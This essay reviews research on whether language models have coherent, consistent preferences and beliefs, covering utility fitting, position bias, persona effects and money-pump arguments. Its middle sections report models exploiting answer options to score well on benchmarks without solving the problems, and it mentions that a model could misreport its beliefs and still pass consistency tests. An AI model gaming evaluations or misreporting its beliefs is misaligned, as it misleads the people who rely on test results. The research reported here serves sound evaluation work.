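Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out in *Incoherent Values?* that philosophers often consider it too easy to fit a utility function to choices, since the function can fit a fixed set of preferences without predicting new ones. They therefore wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements about outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had a model compare every version with 30 other outcomes.

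If a model prefers a clinic that treats 100 patients to a new library, it should also prefer a clinic that treats 200. Ajayi and colleagues counted a model as consistent on a comparison if improving an option never made the model less likely to choose it. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 passed on only 41.3% of comparisons. The test is strict, because one small drop in that likelihood across seven versions of the option counts as a failure, but the result is still far below the perfect monotonicity that Buchanan and Foster found. Buchanan and Foster's models could compare two numbers for return and two for risk, while Ajayi and colleagues' models had to weigh different kinds of things against each other.

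A logit is better understood as a measurement that a utility can help to explain, together with the option's label, the wording of the prompt and the other options on the menu. The utility is useful to the extent that it predicts the model's choices on new menus.

### What a one-token answer reveals about a model that reasons

Buchanan and Foster say they measure the default preference a model has before it reasons. This is the relevant preference if the model answers immediately. If the model reasons first, the default matters only to the extent that it remains after the reasoning.

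Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer at once, to compare the answer before any reasoning with the later ones. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32% of questions. About half of multiple-choice answers and nearly all choices of tool never changed.

Other researchers have looked for the decision inside the model. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether two small models would call a tool, based on the models' internal activity before they had written any reasoning. The classifier scored above 0.9 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

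Altering this activity to push the models towards the opposite decision changed up to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and task. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available controlled the volume. The unaltered model replied that it couldn't play music, while the altered model produced reasoning that led it to set the volume to 100.

*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite in a model that decides whether to intervene. Before the model reasoned, a similar classifier scored 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 possible from the prompt text alone. The decision became much easier to predict only at the end of the reasoning. The comparison with the prompt matters because a classifier may succeed by recognizing an easy question rather than by detecting a decision.

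How much reasoning changes a model's choice may depend on how hard the choice is. If no available tool fits the request, there is little to think about. But in Ajayi and colleagues' comparisons of unlike outcomes, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's consistency from 41.3% to 58.6%, and that of the smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, from 25.3% to 58.2%. A one-token answer probably predicts a reasoning model's easy decisions well but its difficult trade-offs poorly, and those trade-offs are where an owner most needs to know its preferences.

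Reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce position bias. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, and the bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured position was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it. Qwen3 8B also switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second.

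When a model reasons before answering, its final logits are harder to interpret because they depend on the reasoning it has just written, and much of the randomness lies in which line of reasoning it produces. To estimate how often the model would choose option B, a researcher has to generate the whole response many times and count the responses that choose B.

### Trying each option

Answer options can also let a model skip the work that a question is supposed to test. Raman and colleagues found that models answering STEER-ME's questions on profit maximization tried each option and picked the most profitable one instead of working out the best amount.

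In one question, John makes wallets and has 3.3 units of capital. Adding x units costs x² and raises tomorrow's output to 3.97(3.3 + x)^0.45. The average of tomorrow's possible prices is about 2.74, and John values each dollar of tomorrow's revenue at 37 cents today. He should therefore choose x to maximize

0.37 × 2.74 × 3.97(3.3 + x)^0.45 − x²

Solving this from scratch requires calculus. But the question offers only four amounts, 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09, which give values of about 7.10, 7.01, 6.64 and 6.97. A model that can use a calculator can find the right answer, 0.44, by comparing these values, without knowing how to solve a maximization problem. Every correct response that the researchers spot-checked from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this shortcut.

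GPT-4o answered 33.2% of these questions correctly when it could see the options while it reasoned, and 27.1% when it saw them only afterward, which is about two points above guessing. No model got more than 10% right when it had to write its own answer, though the researchers didn't test o1-preview this way.

They also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct". The replaced option was the right answer just often enough that always choosing "No other option is correct" would do no better than guessing. When it was the right answer, accuracy fell by 20.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.1% for o1-preview and 11.2% for GPT-4o. Accuracy fell because comparing the listed options doesn't reveal that a better one is missing. In the wallet question, for example, the best remaining amount without 0.44 on the list is 0.14.

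An agent with a fixed menu should evaluate every option and take the best, although Raman and colleagues call this shortcut cheating. A pricing agent that may choose only from four approved prices could use it safely. The shortcut is a problem when the test is meant to predict how well an agent will do without a menu, for example when it must decide for itself how much to invest.

### Measuring how much the options help

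In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman and colleagues measure this effect across 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They vary whether a model sees the question, whether it sees the options, and whether it reasons before or after seeing them. If a question has k options, A_MC is accuracy with the options shown and A_FT is accuracy without them, they define exploitation as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

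Suppose a model gets 90% of four-option questions right when it sees the options and 60% when it doesn't. Then E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 60% + 10% = 70%, so the options added 20 percentage points beyond what guessing explains.

A model can have a low E even if it uses the options. OpenAI's o3 got 77.34% right without them. If it knew that many answers and guessed the rest, it would score about 83%, so even a perfect score with the options would make E only 0.17.

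Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and reasoning models showed an even larger gap. When a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, the researchers found an innocent explanation in only about 23% of cases, where the model had made a small mistake and then picked the option closest to its result.

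Reasoning models could even find some right answers from the options alone. All of them did better this way than the best of the other models, and Qwen3 32B beat guessing by 13 points. Making the wrong options harder didn't reliably prevent this. Including "No other option is correct" among the options reduced reasoning models' advantage on this test from 12.63 points to 5.29. But they chose that option 55.82% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, because without a question to read they often reasoned that there was a trick.

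Raman and colleagues recommend that a model reason before it sees the options and then pick one with a single token. Accuracy measured this way predicted accuracy without options well. Reasoning models are harder to test this way because most of them start reasoning again when they see the options. Qwen3 is an exception because users can switch off its reasoning for the second step. For other reasoning models, it is safest to leave out the options and grade the answer directly. This is feasible for a profit-maximizing quantity because a program can check the number.

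A question about a model's own preferences has no correct answer, so researchers can't calculate exploitation for it. They also can't hide the options, because a model has to see two portfolios to state a preference between them. They can still reverse the order of the options, reword them and let the model decline to choose, then check whether its preference stays the same.

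## Whether a model's answers belong to one agent

All the consistency axioms, including the one that a preference should stay the same when the question is reworded, assume that the same agent gave all the answers being compared. If one friend prefers Thai food to pizza, a second prefers pizza to curry and a third prefers curry to Thai food, their combined preferences form a cycle, but none of the friends is irrational.

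When a tester asks one person three questions, there is little doubt that one agent gives all the answers. A language model that answers the questions in separate sessions carries nothing over between them unless its software supplies a record. The sessions share the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, but the text given to the model can be quite different in each and may assign it a role, such as "You are a cautious investor".

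Asking a model everything in one session doesn't show that its answers belong to one agent, because the model can see its earlier answers and simply match them. Stating a belief can also influence a later decision, as it does in people. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoided both problems by asking for beliefs and decisions in separate sessions. This keeps the answers independent but makes it less obvious that they belong to the same agent.

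### Four candidates for the agent

Suppose a small hotel uses a language model to choose its coffee supplier. Each day, the model compares two suppliers in a new session.

| Day | Instructions | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | "You are the hotel's purchasing manager." | A over B |
| Tuesday | "You handle purchasing for the hotel." | B over C |
| Wednesday | "You are the hotel's finance director." | C over A |

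If the agent is the weights, it has chosen in a circle, because the same weights produced all three choices. But by this standard almost any capable model is irrational. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B rank policies while playing American politicians, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden". The correlation between the rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, and between those for Sanders and Donald Trump it was 0.13. A model that ranked the policies the same way for every politician would imitate them less accurately without being any more rational.

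The circle can be avoided by treating the weights as having a single, more complicated preference, which includes choosing C over A when acting as finance director. But the same approach would make any set of choices consistent if every difference between prompts counted as a difference in circumstances.

If the agent is the model with a fixed prompt, the hotel has used three agents that each made one choice, so their choices don't form a circle. This definition is easy to apply, since a tester only has to keep the instructions identical and change the options. It is also very narrow, because it counts Monday's and Tuesday's instructions as separate agents even though they mean the same thing. A hotel wouldn't accept a human manager's excuse that the request was phrased differently.

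When a model reasons before it answers, its answers vary somewhat even if the prompt is identical. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave two models cases such as the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. For each case, a model wrote five separate lines of reasoning and was asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. One could therefore treat each line of reasoning as a separate agent, though these agents would have a lot in common, because answers that followed one line helped to predict answers that followed another.

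If the agent is the assigned role, the purchasing manager made Monday's and Tuesday's choices, and the finance director made Wednesday's. The tester can't yet tell whether the purchasing manager's preferences form a circle, because nobody has asked the purchasing manager to compare A with C.

The last candidate is the whole system, including the weights, the prompts, the software, any tools and the records that carry over from day to day. The circle matters here because the hotel pays for all three choices. It could pay a fee for each switch and end up with the supplier it started with, and it would lose the same amount whether one role or two made the choices. However, the records might justify the choices. If Tuesday's notes say that A has started delivering late, choosing C on Wednesday is a response to new information, and the preferences may be stable.

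Which of these candidates is right depends on the purpose of the test. An owner who wants to know whether a system will lose money should test the whole system. A developer comparing models before anyone has decided how to use them can only test the weights with some prompt. In either case, the tester should name the agent before looking at the answers, because the same three choices can pass or fail depending on how the agent is defined.

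### Fixing the role and counting paraphrases

Andrews proposes that the tester fix a role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and check for consistency only within that batch. In the hotel example, Monday's and Tuesday's choices would go into one batch and Wednesday's into another. Andrews also proposes that the tester describe the same formal problem in several ways and count any violations that result.

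Some tests immediately detect when a model answers two wordings of the same question differently. Suppose a forecasting model gives a probability of 0.6 when asked whether it will rain tomorrow, and 0.5 when asked whether tomorrow will bring rain. A bookmaker could buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains from the model for 50 cents under the second wording and sell it back for 60 cents under the first, gaining 10 cents whether or not it rains.

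Inconsistency between wordings is harder to detect in purchases. Suppose apples cost $1 a kilo and pears $2, and a model with $10 buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears under one wording, but 6 of apples and 2 of pears under another. Both baskets cost $10, so the model might be indifferent between them, and Afriat's test finds no violation. To catch this kind of inconsistency, a tester has to change the prices as well as the wording.

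The best argument for the rule is that giving a model a different role can change its goal, but paraphrasing the question shouldn't. A purchasing manager may care most about taste and a finance director about price, and both can be doing their jobs well. An agent's owner also can't control how everyone words their messages to it, so if a buying agent's choice depends on phrasing, a supplier can try different phrasings until the agent chooses its product.

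It can be hard to tell a new role from a paraphrase. "You are a purchasing manager" and "You are a careful purchasing manager" could be two wordings of one role or two different roles, and a developer who wanted a good score could classify every wording that produced inconsistent answers as a new role. Wording can also carry information. A doctor who mentions that 10% of patients die may be giving a warning, while one who mentions that 90% survive may be offering reassurance, so a patient who reacts differently to the two statements isn't necessarily making a mistake.

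The rule also does not cover conflicts between roles, which could be expensive for a firm that has one agent buying and another selling. And a role can itself make a model's answers consistent. A model told to act as "a buyer who always picks the cheapest option" may pass every test, but this shows only that it can follow the instruction.

The rule still seems a sensible default, as long as testers choose the list of roles and wordings in advance. When several roles spend the same owner's money, a second test should pool their choices.

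### What roles and wording change

The first large test of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, appeared in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices, 25 times per run. The goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to oneself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each version 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in total, and gave the same tasks to 347 people. Depending on the goods, 81 to 95 of the model's 100 runs contained no violations.

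They then told the model to act as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education, among other roles, which made little difference to its consistency. Two changes to the format reduced its consistency much more. One replaced prices of the form "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit", which describes the same budget. The other offered 11 points on the budget line instead of letting the model choose freely. People's consistency also fell under these changes, but by much less, according to *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and Liu, 2025), a later summary of the study.

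The researchers calculated each of these scores from 25 decisions in a single format, so the lower scores mean that the model was less consistent within the unfamiliar format. They don't show whether it chose the same goods in both formats. Pooling the formats, as Andrews's rule requires, could have revealed further violations. Similarly, the child and the elderly person could each have been consistent while wanting different things.

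Other roles do seem to affect consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen, who found that models complied substantially less with the same axiom when given expert roles, such as economist or biotechnology expert. This conflicts with the idea that a more specific role produces a more coherent agent.

Tak and colleagues, who found that models followed the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often when they reasoned first, also tested how emotions affect a model's choices. They gave Qwen3-4B emotional personas in the prompt, or altered its internal activity to push it towards an emotion. Both methods modestly lowered its compliance with the axioms, and stronger versions lowered it further. They had a far larger effect on its preferences. The model almost never gambled when it had a fearful persona and reasoning was switched on. An angry persona made it gamble more, even when the sure amount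 was worth more on average.

Pooling answers from a fearful persona and an angry one could produce circular preferences that neither persona has. The fearful persona might choose a certain $5 over a gamble worth $10 on average, while the angry one might choose a gamble worth $4 on average over the certain $5. If both prefer the $10 gamble to the $4 one, the pooled preferences are circular.

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly large effect for wealth. When GPT-4.1 played a rich or a poor person in a simulated gambling session, the two personas' average risk scores were about four standard deviations apart. The model may have learned how wealth affects people's attitude to risk, or it may have acted out a stereotype, and the paper notes that its data can't easily separate these explanations. Either way, a single figure for GPT-4.1's risk aversion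 would be misleading.

Wording, by contrast, seems to matter less in stronger models. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways. In one, the model should act if the probability of an event was above a third. In another, failing to act when the event occurred was twice as bad as acting when it didn't. In the last, acting was a bet that won two points if the event occurred and lost one otherwise. For an agent that maximizes its expected score, all three are equivalent, because 2p is greater than 1 − p exactly when p is greater than a third. Weaker models applied different thresholds to the three versions, and often bet only at a higher probability. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

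This is some support for Andrews's distinction. As models improve, it becomes more reasonable to treat different wordings of a question as addressed to the same agent, but a capable model can still play very different roles. Smolin and Wilder point out, however, that wanting better odds for a bet could reflect risk aversion rather than a mistake.

### Coherent rankings with inconsistent steps

Two studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether a model without an assigned role has coherent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent as models grow. Ajayi and colleagues used some of the same statements and found much incoherence, even in large models.

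Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked most questions ten times in each order. They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

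where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. The chance that a model's preferences among three outcomes were circular fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings stayed much the same across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and long passages of unrelated computer code. These results are the best evidence so far for treating the weights, or at least the weights without an assigned role, as one agent.

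Mazeika and colleagues averaged a model's answers across the two orders of the options. This turns a strong position bias into a 50–50 split, which they interpret as indifference. They support this interpretation by showing that the utilities fit better with averaging. Andrews's rule treats a change of order like a paraphrase, so it would keep the two answers separate, and they could then contribute to a violation.

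In Ajayi and colleagues' test from the previous section, a model passes if it never becomes less likely to choose a statement as the statement improves over seven versions. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Larger models didn't reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Reasoning didn't always help, since GLM-4.5's pass rate was 79.5% without it and 70.7% with it.

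When the models compared two versions of a statement directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Inconsistencies arose when they compared each version with something else. A model might prefer a clinic for 200 patients to one for 100, and the smaller clinic to a library, yet prefer the library to the larger clinic. Mazeika and colleagues would probably have missed this cycle, because their list mostly contained one version of each outcome.

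The two tests also differ in difficulty. Most random pairs from a varied list, such as a kayak and a fall in global poverty, are far apart in value, so small errors in a model's answers are unlikely to change their order. Neighbouring versions of one statement are close together in value, so errors of the same size can put them in the wrong order.

The pass rate also depends on how strict the test is. If each of the six steps between versions had an independent 8% chance of going wrong, the model would pass only about 61% of the time, close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. Their other measures suggest that most of the failures were local dips, since a curve that never changes direction accounted for about 93% of the variation in the models' choices.

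A high pass rate can also be misleading. A model that chose the library however many patients the clinic treated would pass every time, because its choices would never move in the wrong direction. This kind of insensitivity may have raised the pass rate of Opus 4.6, whose choices showed a reliable trend across the seven versions in only 58% of comparisons with reasoning, against an average of 77.2% for all configurations.

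Both studies can therefore be right. Large models seem to have a fairly stable ranking of very different outcomes, but they apply it unreliably when a detail changes. An agent that shops or negotiates mostly chooses between options that differ in details, so Ajayi and colleagues' test is probably more relevant to its owner.

### What a model states and what it chooses

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its choices in concrete scenarios. The distinction is less clear for models than for people, since both kinds of answer are text and the scenarios usually have no real consequences. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, force models to choose between outcomes and describe these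 choices as stated preferences.

They also compared these choices with answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities partly predict open answers but would be a poor guide to any single decision. Mahajan and colleagues found that the apparent size of such gaps also depends on whether models can give neutral answers.

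Models can also be wrong about their own behaviour. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes a simulated demand study in which a model stated its probability of making each choice. These stated probabilities produced a markedly different demand curve from the probabilities behind its actual choices. A firm that asked a model how likely it was to buy at each price could therefore set the wrong price. People similarly struggle to report how strong their preferences are.

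Yamin and colleagues devised a test of beliefs that doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. They gave models the records of patients who might have a condition such as heart disease or diabetes. In one session, a model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about whether the patient has the condition, the model's decision shouldn't provide any further clue about it.

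Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the condition in 40 patients, of whom 20 (half) have it, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 (a sixth) have it. Its decisions separate the patients better than its stated probabilities do, so they seem to draw on information that the probabilities leave out.

Yamin and colleagues found some extra information of this kind in all 16 combinations of four model configurations and four medical tasks, though the amount was usually small. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout.

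They also tested whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. This was clearly true in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly false in one. Passing both tests means the model behaves like some approximately rational agent that believes what it reports. It doesn't prove the model holds those beliefs, because a sophisticated enough model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

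The extra information may come from differences between sessions rather than from a mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and its decisions. Yamin and colleagues collected the probability and the decision in separate sessions, and a model's probability for the same case can vary a lot with the reasoning it writes. If a model reaches 20% in one session and 40% in the next, the second session's decision will contain information that the first session's probability lacks, even if each session is internally consistent. In support of this explanation, Smolin and Wilder could generally predict a model's decisions better from probabilities that followed the same line of reasoning than from those that followed a different one.

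Even so, a strong model's stated probability predicts its other answers fairly well. Smolin and Wilder tried to predict each of a model's other answers about a case, first from its stated probability alone and then from all its remaining answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set.

The accuracy of stated beliefs also affects what researchers can infer about preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin et al., 2026) infers a model's utilities from its decisions and stated probabilities. If a model that maximizes expected utility treats a patient after stating a 20% probability of illness, its utilities must make a missed illness at least four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. But if the model had actually based the decision on a probability of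 50%, the same choice would show only that a missed illness is at least as bad. Researchers who combine a belief from one session with a choice from another could therefore attribute to the model a preference it had in neither session.

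## Whether the axioms are the right standard

The tests of consistency described so far count a broken axiom as a fault. The usual justification is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money and get nothing for it. For an agent that acts on someone's behalf, the argument has three premises:

1. If an agent violates the axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades or bets that it will accept and that will certainly leave it worse off.
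2. Such losses are bad for the person or firm the agent acts for.
3. Satisfying the axioms is the best way to prevent them.

If all three are true, the agent should satisfy the axioms. How convincing they are depends a lot on which axiom is at stake.

### Pumping money out of an agent

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a professor in 1955 who can have one of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. When two salaries differ by $500, the professor prefers the better title, but when they differ by $1,000, the professor prefers the money. The preferences therefore form a circle, with full preferred to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

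The professor starts with the full professorship. The dean charges $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and another $20 to swap that for the full professorship. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

A professor who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this. They would pay for the last swap if they held the associate contract, so accepting the second offer would leave them with the full professorship at a loss. They prefer the assistant contract to that, so they stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for something they wanted.

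But the dean can make foresight work against the professor by asking for money first. In this version there are up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the negotiation:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap it for the associate professorship, free of charge.
3. Swap it for the assistant professorship, free of charge.

The professor reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 3 they would take the assistant contract. At offer 2 they would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant contracts, and they would take the associate contract. At offer 1 they are therefore choosing between paying $20 to keep the full professorship and ending up with the associate contract, and they prefer to pay. So they pay $20 for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

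The professor could resolve at the start to refuse every offer. Gustafsson objects that the professor still prefers the assistant contract at offer 3, so keeping the resolution means acting against that preference, and having made a plan isn't in itself a reason to follow it. If the professor stops preferring the assistant contract, the resolution works, but only because the professor's preferences are no longer circular.

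This objection matters less for software, because a developer can write a rule that blocks suspicious swaps, and the owner won't mind if the rule counts as irrational. But such rules also block good trades. A buying agent that never returns to a former supplier will stay away even after that supplier halves its prices. For circular preferences, it seems better to remove the circularity than to add a rule that guards against it.

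Gustafsson extends the argument to mixture independence. An agent that shows the certainty effect might prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. Suppose it holds a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game, where the ticket gives an 80% chance of $45. Overall, the ticket gives a 20% chance of $45. If the agent reaches the second stage, it may swap the ticket for a certain $30. It knows that it would accept, so it now faces a 25% chance of $30, which it likes less than the original 20% chance of $45. It will therefore pay ten cents now to rule out the swap, although it could keep the ticket for free by declining the swap later.

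This money pump works only on an agent that judges the game by its overall probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's two-stage game, most people preferred the $30 even before the game began, so they would have no reason to pay the ten cents.

Gustafsson finds only what he calls almost a money pump against agents that violate continuity. An agent that puts safety strictly before money, for example, will pay $100 to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. This is not a full money pump because the agent gets something for its $100, though very little.

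Another objection is that the argument would make it irrational even to prefer more money to less. An exploiter could offer an agent a sum of money, then a larger one, and so on forever, on the condition that an agent who never stops must give it all back and pay a penalty. An agent with this preference seems bound to accept every offer and lose. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight can see where accepting every offer leads, so its preferences can't require it to do so. It may still miss out on a gain, because there is no best moment to stop, but it doesn't have to pay for what it already had.

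### How much an owner stands to lose

Few people ever meet a dean like this one. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't matter, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on whom it happens to meet. He says he isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to do harm. That is a fair position in philosophy, but it leaves the second premise with little practical support, since an owner who will never meet an exploiter loses nothing.

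Language models may be exploited more than professors are, because a counterparty can often buy access to the same model and try thousands of offers on it in private, and a sequence that works once may work on every copy. Some losses don't require an exploiter. If an agent keeps changing suppliers in a circle and each change costs $50 in paperwork, its owner loses money even if every supplier is honest.

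Researchers have begun to measure how exploitable models are. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues for both Dutch books and money pumps against language models. Chadwick and colleagues also proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. They found substantial incoherence, which was greater when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase the incoherence about tenfold, which is worrying because real requests are full of such details.

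A model can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose it gives a house a 60% chance of selling by June. A survey will arrive tomorrow, and averaged over everything the survey might report, the model's revised probability would be 50%. A bettor can exploit the difference by trading with the model before and after the survey. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the largest share of the model's wealth that a bettor can be sure of taking, if the model can't lose more than it has:

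D / (1 + D)

Here D is the largest gap between the two sets of probabilities for any event. In this example D is 0.1, so the bettor can take about 9%. The formula doesn't show which probability is wrong, and the original 60% may have been accurate.

An exploiter may gain less from circular preferences. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found violations only in the versions trained for chat. Ajayi and colleagues found that newer models contradict themselves when options differ in details, but an exploiter can't charge more for a swap than the agent thinks the improvement is worth. When the options are nearly equal, that may be very little, so the exploiter would need many swaps.

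These results concern what a bettor or trader could do in principle, but a real agent may have other protection. Its owner can cap its spending, limit how often it may reverse a decision or require approval for large trades. An agent can also lose money because the other side knows more about the goods, which isn't a sign of incoherence. In these arguments, by contrast, the clever bookie knows no more than the agent does, as Rabinowicz describes them.

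### Options that an agent can't compare

The case for completeness is weaker than the case against circular preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may find neither option better without finding them equally good, and no utility function can represent such preferences.

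An exploiter can't count on profiting from such a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent manages a client's city flat and can't rank it against a country house, and a few hundred dollars either way wouldn't change that. The agent might swap the flat for the house, and then swap the house for the flat minus $100, but it might equally well refuse the second swap and keep the house.

Gustafsson has a version that forces the loss, provided that the agent is cautious and rejects any option that could end worse than the alternative and couldn't end better. There are up to four offers, and accepting one ends the negotiation:

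1. Pay $100 and keep the flat.
2. Pay $200 and keep the flat.
3. Swap the flat for the house.
4. Swap the flat for the house and pay $100.

At offer 4 the agent might accept or refuse, since it can't rank the results. If it refused offer 3, it could therefore end up with the house minus $100, and couldn't end up with anything it prefers to the house, so it would accept offer 3. That makes offer 2 a choice between the flat minus $200 and the house, so it might pay the $200. If it refused offer 1, it could therefore lose $200 instead of $100, with no chance of an outcome it prefers, so it pays $100 for a flat the client already owns.

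Critics of this argument have proposed that an agent should never accept an option worse than one it has already refused. An agent that follows this rule and has refused to pay $100 for the flat will also refuse to pay $200, so it can safely turn down offer 1. The rule would sometimes make an agent with circular preferences act against what it wants, but it never does this to an agent whose preferences are merely incomplete, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance.

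Gustafsson replies to proposals of this kind that past refusals no longer matter. If an agent at offer 4 has no preference between the flat and the house minus $100, it is hard to see why taking the house would be irrational, whatever the agent refused earlier. He may be right that rationality doesn't require the rule, but a developer only needs it to work, and the agent loses nothing by following it. The rule does need a record of past refusals, which a model that handles each offer in a new session won't have unless its software keeps one.

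Gustafsson's arguments for continuity and for the full version of mixture independence depend on completeness, but his argument against circular preferences doesn't. Someone who rejects completeness can therefore still object to the professor's preferences while doubting that a rational agent must maximize expected utility.

For an agent that acts for a client, a gap in its ranking of the options can be useful information. If nothing the client has said settles whether they would prefer the flat or the house, the agent should ask, but an agent that always has a ranking will never see a reason to ask.

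### Unknown odds

Suppose a clinic's usual supplier delivers late 30% of the time. A new supplier has no record, and the clinic's agent can only estimate that it would deliver late between 5% and 45% of the time. The agent will switch if it uses the midpoint, 25%, but will stay with the usual supplier if it assumes the worst case, 45%.

The second agent's rule has its own axiomatic foundation. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1989 that preferences satisfy a certain set of axioms exactly when the agent considers a range of possible probabilities and maximizes expected utility under the worst of them. Their axioms require mixture independence only for mixtures with an option that is the same whatever happens. The rule produces the choices in Ellsberg's urn that Savage's axioms forbid. Both standards have a representation theorem, so having one can't settle which is right. Andrews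 notes that economists have developed tests of such alternative standards that need only a finite number of choices, so a tester could apply them to a model.

Gustafsson argues that Ellsberg's pattern is open to a money pump too. As in the two-stage game, the agent pays in advance to avoid a trade that it knows it will later want to make. That payment is a real cost, and preparing for the worst also means that the clinic will never find out how good the new supplier is. This seems too cautious for office stationery, but many managers would want exactly this caution for a medicine that patients can't go without, and STEER would mark it as a bias.

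### What a menu reveals

The economist Amartya Sen gave an example of reasonable menu dependence. An acquaintance invites you to tea, and you accept rather than go home. If the acquaintance had offered you tea or cocaine, you might have gone home. Adding cocaine to the menu reverses your ranking of tea and going home because you learn something about your host from the offer. An agent that buys a watch from a website and then notices that the site also sells counterfeits has the same kind of reason to change its mind.

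The standard reply is that tea with a respectable acquaintance and tea with a drug user are different outcomes, so no preference has reversed. Gustafsson makes a similar reply about someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Staying at home looks cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering, and a person may reasonably care about that.

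This saves the axiom but makes it harder to apply. If every difference between menus creates a new outcome, no choice can violate menu independence. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. A tester who follows him has to decide which differences it is rational to care about before marking any answer wrong, and the axioms don't help with that.

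Some test questions avoid the problem better than others. When Buchanan and Foster added a clearly worse portfolio to a menu, the prompt stated the return and risk of every portfolio, so the addition revealed nothing about the other two. Sen's example therefore doesn't justify a change in a model's odds in that test, though it might justify a model's reaction to a new product in a shop, where the range on offer can indicate quality.

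### Whose attitude to risk?

STEER's default answer key assumes risk neutrality, which is a convention, not an axiom. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) makes no assumption about a model's utility function, on the grounds that any specific choice would be hard to justify. Experimenters can usually assume that people want more money, but it is difficult to give a model a credible stake in a simulated decision.

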